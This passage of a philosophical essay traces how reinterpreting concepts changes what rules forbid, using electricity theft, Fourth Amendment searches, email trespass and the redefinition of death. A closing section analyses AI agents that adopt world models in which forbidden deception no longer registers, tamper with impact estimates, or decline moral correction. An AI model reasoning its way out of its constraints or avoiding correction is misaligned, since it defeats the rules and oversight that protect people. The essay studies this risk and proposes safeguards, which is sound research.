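In England, Parliament had dealt with the theft of electricity as early as 1882. Section 13 of the Theft Act 1968 now makes it an offence to dishonestly use electricity without authority or cause it to be wasted or diverted. In *Low v Blease* (1975), a man had entered a building as a trespasser and made a telephone call. Prosecutors charged him with burglary, which can consist of stealing after entering a building as a trespasser, and argued that he had stolen the electricity used for the call. The court held that electricity isn't "property" under the Act, so using it wasn't theft and the man hadn't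 committed burglary.

Parliament's special offence covered the electricity but not the burglary, because the burglary rule relied on the general concept of stealing. A new prohibition can therefore leave gaps in every other rule that uses the old concept.

### From a Dutch meter to a virtual amulet

The Dutch Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1921, about a dentist in The Hague who sometimes stopped his electricity meter to use current for free. Article 310 of the Dutch criminal code punishes anyone who "takes away a good that belongs to another" with the intent to take unlawful possession (translation from Koster's blog post *Text of the ruling in the Dutch VW property case*). The judges reasoned that the article exists to protect people's assets and doesn't define "good". Since electricity has value and people can control it, the court held that the dentist had taken a good.

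Dommering (2013), in *De door het recht bestuurde wereld is altijd virtueel geweest*, follows the word "good" through later cases. In 1982 the court held that money in a bank account is a good, because of its function in society. In 1995 it held that a PIN isn't a good, because a PIN is a combination of digits in somebody's mind. A year later, in the case of an employee who had taken his company's diskettes home and copied them, it held that the data weren't a good, because a person who controls a good must lose that control when someone else gains it.

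In September 2007 two youths stopped a 13-year-old on his way home, took him to a house, beat and kicked him, and threatened him with knives until he logged in to RuneScape, an online game in which players collect treasure. They then transferred a virtual amulet and mask from his account to one of theirs. The defence argued that the objects were intangible and, unlike electricity, had no economic value, according to AP's *Online game theft earns real-world conviction* (2012). The Supreme Court upheld the theft conviction and ordered 144 hours of community service. It noted that the objects had real value for the players, who had to spend time and effort to get them, and that the victim had lost his exclusive control of them within the game.

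The objects were also data, and the court had earlier said that data cannot be taken. The judges replied that something can have features of both data and goods, and borderline cases depend on the circumstances. On the same day they held that prepaid call minutes are goods.

Dommering complains that the court moves between physical objects and social functions, so that nobody can predict what counts as a good. He thinks a charge of extortion or threats would have been safer in the RuneScape case, and suspects that the 1921 ruling has done more harm than good. In his view the dentist interfered with the measurement of electricity and did not steal energy. *Dutch Supreme Court 2012* (2013) adds that the game's producer owned the amulet and lost nothing. A post on the law blog Madisonian defends the RuneScape ruling, because the attackers used real violence, outside the rules of the game, to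 get something they valued.

The requirement that one person lose what another gains fits all these outcomes better than the court's shifting reasons suggest. Spent call minutes, a transferred amulet and the electricity that lit the dentist's rooms are all lost to their original holders, while the owner of a copied file still has it. But this test leaves out much that people now want to protect. Dommering points out that the employee with the diskettes wanted the information, and he could take its economic value without depriving the company of any files.

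### Searches without entry

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution gives people a right to be secure in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures (reprinted in Bomboy (2026), *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). When the amendment was ratified in 1791, it was hard to search a house without entering it. During Prohibition, federal agents investigated Roy Olmstead, who ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle. They tapped telephone lines in the basement of his office building and in the streets near several houses, and listened for months without a warrant.

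In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that this was not a search. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the agents had only listened, without entering a house or office or taking anything, and that the wires outside were no more part of a house than the roads they ran beside. Justice Louis Brandeis objected that the amendment was meant to protect people's privacy, and that the government would find increasingly subtle ways to invade it without physically searching their belongings.

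Taft had said that Congress could protect telephone calls by legislation, and in 1934 it did, by forbidding people to intercept and disclose them. But the courts didn't apply the statute to hidden microphones, and still asked whether police had physically entered the property. In 1942 the Supreme Court found no search when agents held a listening device against the wall of an office. In 1961 it found a search when police pushed a microphone on a spike through a wall until it touched a heating duct, although the people overheard had lost the same privacy in both cases.

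The court abandoned the requirement of entry in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had fixed a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth that Charles Katz used for illegal bets. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the amendment "protects people, not places". Later courts adopted the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society be prepared to recognise the expectation as reasonable. Justice Hugo Black dissented, relying on the amendment's literal wording. He argued that eavesdropping was an old practice known to the drafters, who could have mentioned it if they had wanted to forbid it.

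Harlan's test shares a weakness with the predicted baseline for coercion, because the people it restrains can change what others expect. In 1979 the court imagined a government announcing on television that it would enter every home without a warrant, after which nobody would expect privacy at home. The court said judges would then have to ask what people ought to be able to expect, much as Nozick switches to a moral baseline for the beaten slave.

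*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) has a milder version of this problem. Agents in a car pointed a thermal camera at a house to detect heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The court called this a search because the camera revealed details of the home that the agents could otherwise have learned only by going in. But it limited the rule to technology that the general public doesn't use, so a home could lose protection just because thermal cameras became cheap enough for general use.

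In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for 28 days. The majority held that this was a search because the police had physically intruded on the car to get information. Justice Antonin Scalia explained that *Katz* had added to the old trespass test without replacing it. An act can therefore count as a search under either test, which is safer than relying on expectations of privacy alone. An agent could likewise keep the old definition of a prohibition in force when it adopts a new one.

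The test of trespass doesn't help when a company already holds the records. In the 1970s the U.S. Supreme Court held that people lose their expectation of privacy in what they hand over to a bank or a telephone company. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for months of records that showed which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The latest ruling is *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to supply data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the crime. They narrowed the list in stages until Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

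The police had looked at a few hours of location records, a much shorter period than in *Carpenter*, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out. The court held that this was still a search. Google's records located a phone to within about twenty metres roughly every two minutes and could suggest which floor of a building it was on. The majority also said Chatrie had not shared his movements with Google in the normal sense of wanting somebody to see them. The vote was 6–3, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

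The Fourth Amendment bars only unreasonable searches, so an act that counts as a search may still be legal. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

### Electrons on a server

Physical contact mattered again when American companies sued over unwanted email. They relied on *trespass to chattels*, the old civil wrong of interfering with someone's movable property. A landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage, but the owner of a movable object generally has to show some harm. In a standard textbook example, a child climbs on a stranger's large dog and pulls its ears, and the owner has no claim if the dog is unhurt.

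In *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions* (1997), an internet provider sued a company that kept sending bulk advertisements to its customers after being told to stop. The federal court in Ohio held that electronic signals are physical enough for a trespass. Although the machines still worked, the court found that the messages had harmed the provider by using up disk space and processing power and driving customers away.

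The harm was smaller in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge ran a site for comparing auctions, and its software visited eBay's site about 100,000 times a day, at most 1.53% of the requests eBay received. A federal judge in California ordered the company to stop. He reasoned that it was using eBay's capacity and that many others would do the same if he allowed it.

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the emails at issue put no measurable load on Intel's computers. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. He did not breach any security, and he took people off his list when they asked. Intel complained that its staff had wasted time on the messages. The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. The majority held that trespass to chattels requires harm to the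 property or to the owner's use of it, and that a distressing email does not injure a computer, just as a distressing letter does not injure a mailbox.

The law professor Richard Epstein urged the court to treat a server like land, so that Intel wouldn't have to prove damage, but the majority refused. Every email and telephone call moves electrons in somebody else's equipment. If such contact were enough for liability, the rule would cover nearly all unwelcome communication, much as a rule against coercion would cover nearly all contact with people if every cause of a choice counted as coercion. The harm requirement had mattered little when trespassers had to physically handle things, but it became essential once ordinary communication involved contact with other people's equipment.

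English prosecutors had trouble fitting computer hacking into older criminal offences. They sometimes charged hackers with abstracting electricity, which was accurate but had little to do with the computer owners' complaint. They charged Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold with forgery for using other people's passwords to get into Prestel, an early online service. Forgery required a "false instrument" on which information was recorded or stored. In 1988 the House of Lords held that a password the system kept only momentarily, while checking it, didn't meet this requirement. Parliament then passed the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which made unauthorised access an offence in itself.

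### Why criminal courts may not argue by analogy

German judges may use a criminal statute's purpose to choose among the possible meanings of its words. They may not punish an act that falls outside those meanings just because it resembles a crime, though they may use analogy in a defendant's favour. The German constitution allows punishment only if a statute made the act punishable before the defendant committed it, and the European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar rule.

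The ban lets people find out in advance what they could go to prison for, and it leaves parliament to decide what is a crime. In 1935 the Nazi government replaced it with a provision that let courts punish any act that deserved punishment according to the basic idea of a criminal statute and "healthy popular feeling". Danzig, then a free city with a Nazi government, adopted the same rule. The Permanent Court of International Justice found the rule incompatible with the city's constitution, because people could be punished for acts that the law hadn't enabled them to recognise as offences. The ban had let some people take electricity without paying until 1900, but that did little harm compared with the rule that replaced it.

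Dutch law has the same ban, so the ban alone doesn't explain why the Dutch dentist was guilty and his German counterparts weren't. The judges disagreed about how broadly a word can be read before interpretation becomes analogy. "Good" suggests something of value, and may cover more than "thing". They also disagreed about how much weight to give physics, since reading a law literally doesn't settle whether to use a word's everyday or scientific meaning. *Recht und Elektrizität* (Hövermann, 2018) traces the larger history this dispute belongs to, from 1887 to 1938.

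The reasons for the ban are much weaker when the rule restrains the state. After *Katz*, the police had to get a warrant, but nobody went to prison for an act that had been legal when he did it. Civil trespass falls in between, because an order to stop sending emails applies only to the future, but damages for emails already sent can come as a surprise.

An agent's own prohibition is more like the Fourth Amendment than like a theft statute. It restrains the agent to protect other people, and the agent faces no prison sentence if it reads the rule broadly. But an agent that counted every unwelcome message as a trespass would be nearly useless. An agent could also use a rule's purpose to narrow it. If it may set aside the words whenever they seem to serve no purpose, it can argue its way out of a prohibition. It would be safer to let the agent use purpose to add cases that the words leave out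 than to remove cases they plainly cover.

Literal readings also have the advantage of exposing gaps in the law when a court makes them publicly. When the Reichsgericht acquitted people who had tapped electric current, everyone could see the gap, and parliament closed it. An agent that reads its rule literally and finds that the rule no longer applies issues no public judgment, so nobody will know the rule needs repair unless the agent reports its finding before acting.

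## The redefinition of death and who may revise a moral concept

In 1968, a committee of mostly doctors proposed a new criterion of death, which changed what the rule against killing forbade doctors to do. The judges and parliaments that dealt with stolen electricity, by contrast, were deciding how a rule applied to other people.

### How irreversible coma became death

For most of history, breathing, heartbeat and consciousness stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which of them separated a living person from a corpse. Mechanical ventilators made the decision necessary, because they could keep air moving through a patient's lungs, and so keep her heart beating, after her brain had permanently stopped working.

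Under American law, such a patient was alive. In 1958, the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered a claim that Lucy Smith had died at the same moment as her husband in a car accident, although she had survived in a coma for 17 days. The judges refused to hear medical evidence because they thought it beyond serious dispute that someone who is breathing is not dead. On that view, a surgeon who removed her heart during the coma would have killed her.

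In *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare patients in irreversible coma dead. The patient must not respond even to intense pain, must have no reflexes in the eyes or throat, and must make no effort to breathe when doctors turn off the ventilator for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirms the diagnosis. Doctors must repeat the tests at least 24 hours later, and the results don't count if the patient has taken barbiturates or is colder than 32.2°C. The temperature limit excludes heart patients whom surgeons cool until their brains show no electrical activity.

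The committee gave two reasons for the change. Comatose patients were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on other people who needed the beds, and "obsolete criteria" could cause controversy when doctors wanted organs for transplants. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton 2025) explains why a new criterion would help with both. Doctors had no accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator until 1976, when the courts began to provide one in the case of Karen Ann Quinlan. Transplant surgeons could take vital organs only from the dead, under what is now called the *dead donor rule*. If patients in irreversible coma were already dead, a doctor could turn off the ventilator, or a surgeon could take a heart that was still beating, without killing anyone.

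The committee said openly that it wanted this legal effect. Although the patient's body is in the same state either way, the committee told doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was still alive under existing law.

No legislature had amended the law of homicide. In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink use brain death as an example of how a new technology can have moral effects by affecting a concept. Historians disagree about how much the demand for organs mattered. The neurologist Eelco Wijdicks concluded that it was not the main motive for the new criterion, as even *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, which opposes that criterion, acknowledges.

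The criterion reached a court because of an operation in Virginia in May 1968, before the report came out. Surgeons removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall, about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was dead before the operation. According to Clinton, no American court had previously accepted this as a legal definition of death.

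By then Kansas had passed the first statute recognising brain death, in 1970, at the request of a university transplant programme. The legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass objected that the statute seemed to create two kinds of death and, by mentioning transplants, suggested that organ donors might count as dead sooner than other people. Their own model statute did not mention transplants. Other states adopted different wordings, so a patient could be legally dead in one state but not in another.

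The Uniform Determination of Death Act, published in 1980 and backed by a presidential commission in 1981, was meant to end this. Under the Act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. It is now law in 37 states.

### Where else the line could go

The commission rejected two rival proposals. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that consciousness is essential to human beings, so a person dies when the parts of the brain needed for it are destroyed, even if she still breathes unaided. Paul Byrne, a doctor who specialised in newborns, argued with two colleagues in 1979 that loss of function never proves permanent loss, so nobody is dead until the whole brain has been physically destroyed. The choice of criterion determines which patients a rule against killing protects:

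| Patient | Heartbeat and breathing | Whole brain | Consciousness (Veatch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In irreversible coma, with a ventilator and a beating heart | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Permanently unconscious, but breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Dead |
| Conscious, with a heart that has stopped for good and a machine circulating her blood | Unclear: no heartbeat, but her blood still flows | Alive | Alive |

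Doctors have kept real people conscious in the third patient's condition. Such cases are one reason not to simply go back to the old criterion, which assumed that once the heart stopped, the body's other functions would soon stop too.

The commission chose a whole-brain standard because doctors couldn't diagnose permanent loss of consciousness reliably enough, and because a bigger break with tradition might have reduced support for the Act. It deliberately avoided saying how the two halves of its definition were related. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues wanted the Act to state that all death is death of the brain, and that a stopped heart matters only as evidence of it. The commission considered this an unnecessary break with tradition.

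### A stalled revision and a pump

Most defenders of the whole-brain criterion said the brain holds the body together as a single organism, so without it only a collection of organs is left. In 1998, the neurologist Alan Shewmon showed this was false. Patients who meet the criterion can fight infection, go through puberty or carry a pregnancy, and *The Enigma of Brain Death* notes that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis.

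Medical practice has also drifted from the wording of the Act. According to The Hastings Center, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control urine concentration. Under a literal reading of the Act, these patients are alive. But the Act also requires doctors to follow accepted medical standards, and the standard tests don't check the hypothalamus.

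The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, tried to fix this. One option in its 2023 draft would have replaced "all functions of the entire brain" with permanent coma, loss of spontaneous breathing and loss of brainstem reflexes, which is roughly what doctors test for. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) jointly objected that this would substitute partial brain death for whole brain death. The drafters couldn't agree and stopped work later that year, leaving the 1980 Act in place. In an email quoted by Heartland Daily News, they said they would keep watching for a possible way forward, but they scheduled no more meetings.

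The other half of the definition is now also in dispute. *Normothermic regional perfusion* begins after a family has decided to end treatment, the patient's circulation has stopped, and a doctor has declared death. Minutes later, surgeons block the vessels that lead to the head, then attach a pump that sends warm blood through the organs to keep them healthy for transplant.

NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) sets out the objection. A resuscitation team could sometimes restart a heart that stopped a few minutes ago, so doctors who declare death at that point are relying on nobody trying. They declare death because circulation has stopped, but the pump then restores it. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross concludes that surgeons are taking organs from people who are no longer dead.

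A defender could answer that only circulation to the brain matters. That is close to Bernat's view that all death is brain death, which the commission declined to adopt, so the Act doesn't settle whether the answer is right. On this answer, the clamps both prevent the donor from regaining any awareness and ensure that she also meets the brain criterion. Surgeons who use them are then relying on a favourable reading of "dead" and also arranging the facts so that the word applies.

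The clamps have sometimes failed. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025), a notice from the network that runs the American transplant system, confirmed reports of blood returning to donors' brains, though it called them extremely rare. On 6 November 2026, the network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, effective 6 December. It requires surgeons to cut the vessels to the head as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away. It also recommends against drugs that paralyse the donor, since these could hide signs of life. Critics told NPR that most surgeons already cut the vessels and that the policy doesn't address whether the donors are dead.

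### Conceptual engineering

Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts *conceptual engineering*. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020), David Chalmers distinguishes several varieties, including making a new concept and repairing an old one. The difference affects whom a prohibition protects. If the Harvard committee had only introduced the term "irreversible coma", the rule against killing would have protected the same patients as before, and someone would have had to argue for an exception. Because the committee revised "death", every rule that used the word changed at once, including the rules on murder, inheritance and burial.

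Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of such revision in 1950. He used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. Zoologists did this when they replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which had included whales, with one that excludes them. The whole-brain criterion does fairly well by these standards. It agrees with the old criterion about nearly everyone who has ever died, it comes with tests, and it made transplants easier. But Carnap was thinking mainly of science, and his standards don't include a check on who loses by the change.

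In her *ameliorative analysis*, Sally Haslanger asks what a concept is for and, if that purpose is legitimate, what concept would serve it best. In 2000, she proposed defining women partly by their subordinate social position because she wanted a concept that would help people identify and fight injustice. Under her method, the Harvard committee would have to say what "dead" is for. If its purpose in the rule against killing is to mark when a human being stops having a claim to protection, a shortage of beds is no reason to say that the claim has ended.

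P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that replacing a concept doesn't answer the questions people asked with the old one. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. A mother who asks whether her daughter is dead could make the same complaint if the doctor says yes and means that the daughter meets the 1968 criteria. Alfonso Gómez-Lobo, a member of a later presidential council, put the objection in terms of reference. He said that if people redefine "triangle" as a figure with four straight sides, the word will refer to different figures.

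McGee, Gardiner and Jansen (2023), in *A New Defense of Brain Death as the Death of the Human Organism*, respond with a better triangle example. A three-sided figure drawn on a ball has curved sides, and its angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Euclid's concept of a triangle doesn't settle whether this figure is one, and people can extend the concept to include it while still talking about the same thing. McGee and colleagues think brain-dead patients were in a similar position, neither clearly alive nor clearly dead, until lawmakers decided the question.

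This is a good answer to the charge that any redefinition changes the subject. It is less helpful for deciding which way to extend the concept, since McGee and colleagues accept that calling these patients alive would have stretched the concept of life in the same way. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan, replying to Veatch, thought it worse to treat a living human being as a corpse than the reverse. If she is right, the rule should continue to protect anyone whose status is really undecided.

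Herman Cappelen replies to Strawson more generally in his 2018 book *Fixing Language*. He argues that a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, can change while its users stay on the same topic. People who say that marriage is valuable may be talking about the same thing as people who said it in 1950, although the word now covers more couples. This is only partly reassuring for a prohibition, because a revised rule may still be about killing and yet no longer protect someone it used to protect.

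Cappelen also doubts that anyone controls what words mean, partly because he favours the causal-historical view, on which a word's reference depends on the history of its use. The history of brain death gives him some support. Legislatures changed the legal meaning of "death" in most states within a few years, but families have increasingly gone to court to deny that their relatives are dead.

In 2013, Tim Sundell and David Plunkett offered a way to understand such disputes. Two people may agree on all the facts and mean different things by a word, yet still disagree about which concept the word should express. Sundell and Plunkett call this *metalinguistic negotiation*. In one of their examples, speakers who define "torture" differently disagree about whether waterboarding is torture. The dispute matters because people treat acts differently once they call them torture, and calling someone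 dead has at least as many consequences.

Robert Truog and Franklin Miller would deny that their disagreement with the defenders of brain death is of this kind, because they think it is a matter of fact that brain-dead patients are biologically alive. McGee and colleagues reply that this follows only from a definition of death that Truog and Miller recommend, on which an organism is alive as long as it resists decay. I think McGee and colleagues are right about the definition, but facts still matter to which definition we choose. Shewmon's findings removed the main reason people had given for calling these patients dead, although one could accept the findings without calling the patients alive.

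In *Changing the Conversation About Brain Death*, Truog and Miller suggest treating brain death as a legal status. A legally dead person could still be biologically alive, just as a legally blind person may see a little. This would make the law more honest, but it would also make clear that the dead donor rule permits surgeons to take organs from living bodies.

### Who may revise a concept that protects people

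Matthieu Queloz argues in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025) that a concept has authority over people, meaning that they have reason to let it guide them, if it meets a need that arises from their concerns, abilities and circumstances. Nobody needed a precise criterion of death before ventilators. By the same reasoning, a concept can lose authority when circumstances change. After the Quinlan case, doctors could lawfully withdraw treatment from living patients, so they had less need to call those patients dead to free their beds, though the need for organs remained.

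Patients' needs conflict, however. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and about 12 die every day because there are too few organs. A patient on a ventilator needs protection from being used as a source of organs. Queloz's test explains why a concept might deserve to guide people, but someone still has to decide whose needs take priority.

Experts have the best claim to revise a moral concept if revision is mostly a matter of knowing the facts. Hilary Putnam pointed out that most speakers leave it to experts to tell gold from other metals, and the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School said that whether a patient meets its criteria is "solely a medical issue". It is hard to disagree about the tests, but a neurologist's skill in predicting that a patient will never wake up doesn't qualify her to say that surgeons may take his heart. Henry Beecher, the committee's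 chairman, partly saw this. He wrote in 1970 that only a very bold man would try to define death, and claimed to have changed only the criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* also separates the definition from the criteria, but changing the criteria is enough to change whom the rule against killing protects.

Legislatures can claim that voters chose them to settle such conflicts, that they act publicly, and that they can repeal their mistakes. Beecher opposed statutes because he thought the law would hold back a fast-moving field. His argument supports letting doctors choose the tests, but only weakly supports letting them decide who is protected. A more serious worry is that legislators may act for whoever asks, as they did in Kansas.

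The people a concept protects have the most to lose when it is revised, so they have a strong claim to be consulted. Patients in irreversible coma can't be consulted, so others have to speak for them. Disability organisations sent comments on the stalled revision, according to Bopp Law Firm's *Uniform Determination of Death Act*. People can also decide in advance. In New Jersey, doctors may not declare death by brain criteria if the patient had religious objections. The family of Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old whom a California hospital declared dead in 2013, moved her to New Jersey, where she remained legally alive until 2018.

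A drawback of letting people choose their own definition of death is that two patients in the same condition can differ in whether they are alive. Personal choice also works only for concepts that can vary from person to person. A murder victim cannot choose the definition of murder that applies to her killer, and people waiting for organs are affected by how everyone else defines death.

Finally, everyone who uses a word has a say in what it means. If most speakers don't accept a revision, they will misunderstand a rule that relies on it. Queloz and Friedemann Bieber argued in 2022 that it should be difficult to bring a new concept into general use, because anyone who could do so easily would have a dangerous power over how other people think. They allow for professions that need to coordinate their terms. But general usage protects minorities poorly, since majorities have often used "person"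 in ways that excluded some people.

Doctors can say whether a brain will recover, and a legislature can decide the legal consequences, but neither should remove protection from a group without hearing from people who could end up in it. Extending protection to a new group calls for less caution, though it can also burden others.

### When the revisers are bound by the rule

Ten of the thirteen members of the Harvard committee were doctors, and the other three were a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science. One of the doctors, Joseph Murray, had performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954, and another, John Merrill, had worked with him on it. No member was there to represent patients or families.

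That doesn't show the criterion was wrong. Doctors knew most about the problem because they faced it, and many of them had no interest in transplants. But people bound by a rule have a reason to conclude that it doesn't apply, and they may not notice how much that reason affects them, so their judgment can be biased even when they are sincere.

The committee did recommend one safeguard, that the doctors who declare death take no part in transplanting the patient's organs. It is still in use. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, a statement by organ procurement organisations updated in May 2026, says that the treating team determines death independently of the donation process. This protects a patient from a doctor who wants her organs for transplant, but not from a criterion that is too broad, because an independent and honest doctor will apply the same criterion.

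Capron and Kass's model statute offered better protection against a biased criterion because it applied the same definition of death to donors and non-donors. Under such a law, nobody can loosen the definition only for people whose organs are wanted, and doctors and legislators have to accept it for themselves and their families. The committee also helped by publishing its reasons, which has allowed critics to quote the sentence about organs for more than fifty years.

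The Uniform Law Commission's procedure was stricter. Its drafting committee had 13 lawyers, with neurologists and philosophers as observers (Advisory Board, 2022), and opponents could comment on drafts. Without agreement, the old definition stayed in force. Keeping it seems the right default for a rule that protects people, although this couldn't stop medical practice from moving away from the Act's text.

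The transplant network has been less strict. In *Response to Questions from the Community*, published by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, it promised a public comment period before approving any policy on the pump. The board then adopted the first phase as an emergency measure, before the public could comment. Urgency is a fair reason for adding safeguards to operations that surgeons are already performing. But the response's section on the definition of death discusses only how to keep blood out of the brain, so the network has regulated the procedure without answering the objection that it breaks the dead donor rule.

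A further safeguard in 1968 could have been to require the revisers to describe the effect of their change in the old terms as well. Whether a revision takes protection away from anyone depends on the concept being revised, and by the new criterion nobody lost anything, because the patients were already dead. In the old terms, the Harvard committee would have had to write that a surgeon may sometimes remove the heart of a living patient who will never wake up. Some people would accept that, and Truog and Miller have argued for replacing the dead donor rule with one based on consent. But everyone would have recognised it as an exception to the prohibition on killing, and could have debated it as one.

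## Whether an agent would choose the world model that frees it

Courts and legislatures had to decide whether to accept the Harvard committee's proposed criterion of death, but an agent that revises its own world model may not have to convince anyone. Suppose two models predict equally well, but only one contains the type of act that a rule forbids. If anything besides prediction influences the agent's choice, it has a reason to adopt the other model, because the rule would then no longer restrict it.

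### Two models and two plans

A hypothetical agent sells software under a rule against deceiving customers. In model A, customers have beliefs, so the agent can recognise deception. Model B predicts what customers will do from what they have seen, without representing beliefs, so nothing in it counts as deception. The agent has an honest sales plan worth 60 and a misleading one worth 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
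|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions about who will buy | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Honest plan | 60, permitted | 60, permitted |
| Misleading plan | 100, forbidden | 100, permitted |
| Best permitted plan | 60 | 100 |

If the agent picks the model with the lower error, it picks A. Suppose instead that it treats models as equally good when their errors differ by less than 0.5 percentage points, and then prefers the one that allows the better plan. It would pick B, accepting 0.3 points more error for a gain of 40 from the better plan. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, it would pick A.

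An agent can have the same bias without an explicit tolerance. If it scores each model by the value of the best permitted plan minus λ times the percentage error, A gets 60 − 4.0λ and B gets 100 − 4.3λ. B scores higher unless λ is more than about 133. If the errors were equal, B would score higher for any λ. The bias never favours keeping the constraint, because removing a constraint can only add options.

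Searching through more models makes the problem worse. If 100 models fall within the tolerance and each has an independent 5% chance of lacking the forbidden act, the chance that at least one lacks it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Model B probably contains some state that plays the part of a customer's false belief, as with the fraud planned in neuroscientific terms. So the agent may be able to escape the rule without a very different picture of the world, as long as its model describes that state in terms other than belief.

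### Choice, training and discovery

The agent might adopt B deliberately, because it sees that A rules out the more profitable plan. Training could also produce B without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system for sales, training strengthens whatever internal processing leads to more sales, and a version that doesn't recognise deception may sell more. Finally, the agent might discover that B predicts better, in which case an agent with nothing to gain would switch too.

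Research on low-impact AI describes an agent's incentive to switch world models deliberately. In one common design, an agent maximises V − μP, where V is the value of completing its task, P is a penalty for changing the world compared with some baseline, and μ is the penalty's weight. The agent has to estimate P with its own world model. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that the agent can therefore improve its score by adopting a model that gives a lower estimate of P, even if its actions do just as much damage.

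They compare this to an agent that tampers with its own reward signal, but think the incentive to tamper with a world model is greater, because this also helps the agent achieve goals in the real world. In 2023, they knew of little work on the problem. When they describe one measure of impact, they assume that the agent doesn't tamper with its world model in this way.

### Whether the agent would refuse

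There is a good argument that an agent wouldn't deliberately choose B. It has to choose while it still uses A, and A predicts that it will deceive customers after the switch. If it judges the switch by its present values, it should refuse, as a pacifist would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

This argument works for an agent whose goal is to keep deception rare. Suppose such an agent counts the misleading plan's deception as a loss of 200, no matter when it happens. Switching is then worth 100 − 200 = −100, and keeping A is worth 60, so the agent keeps A.

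But a constraint of Nozick's kind doesn't require the agent to minimise its own later violations. The rule permits switching to B, because adopting a model deceives nobody. After the switch, it also permits the misleading plan, because according to B that plan deceives nobody. The agent gets 100 instead of 60 without ever doing anything it regards at the time as deception.

Its developers could extend the rule to future acts by forbidding anything the agent expects to lead it to deceive someone. Under Model A, the switch would then break the rule. But the extended rule might forbid too much. If the agent expects to deceive someone eventually whatever it does, it has no permitted option, like the delivery service for which every departure time led to a death. A narrower addition would forbid only adopting a model that leaves the agent unable to recognise deception.

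Both additions depend on the agent foreseeing what the switch will do. It may not foresee this if it moves from A to B through many small revisions that each reclassify only a few cases. And if training replaces A with B, the agent makes no choice for its present values to guide.

### Motivated value selection

Judging by present values also has a drawback. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents that learn their values from people and can influence what they learn. One example is an agent that gives equal probability to two moral views. Under one, only baking cakes has value, and under the other, only causing deaths does. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which view is right before choosing.

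Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its present, evenly divided values, which count each cake or death as half a point. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake or cause three deaths, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5. It therefore chooses not to ask. The resistance to change that would make an agent refuse model B also makes this agent refuse correction.

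Armstrong then has the agent judge each outcome by the values it would hold in that outcome. This fails if the agent already expects to hear that cake is right, because asking is then worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it would avoid asking. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to ask. In both cases it seeks or avoids moral information depending on what the answer would let it achieve.

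His remedy is a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. The agent may learn which view is right, but its actions may not change the probability it expects to eventually give each view. He found that this has to hold conditional on every fact as well as on average.

The same requirement makes sense for interpreting a prohibition. An agent could read a rule narrowly when obeying it would interfere a lot with its goals, and broadly when obeying it would interfere little. Its average reading would stay the same, so a test of the average would miss the bias, but a test that took the amount of interference into account would catch it.

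### Motivated reasoning in language models

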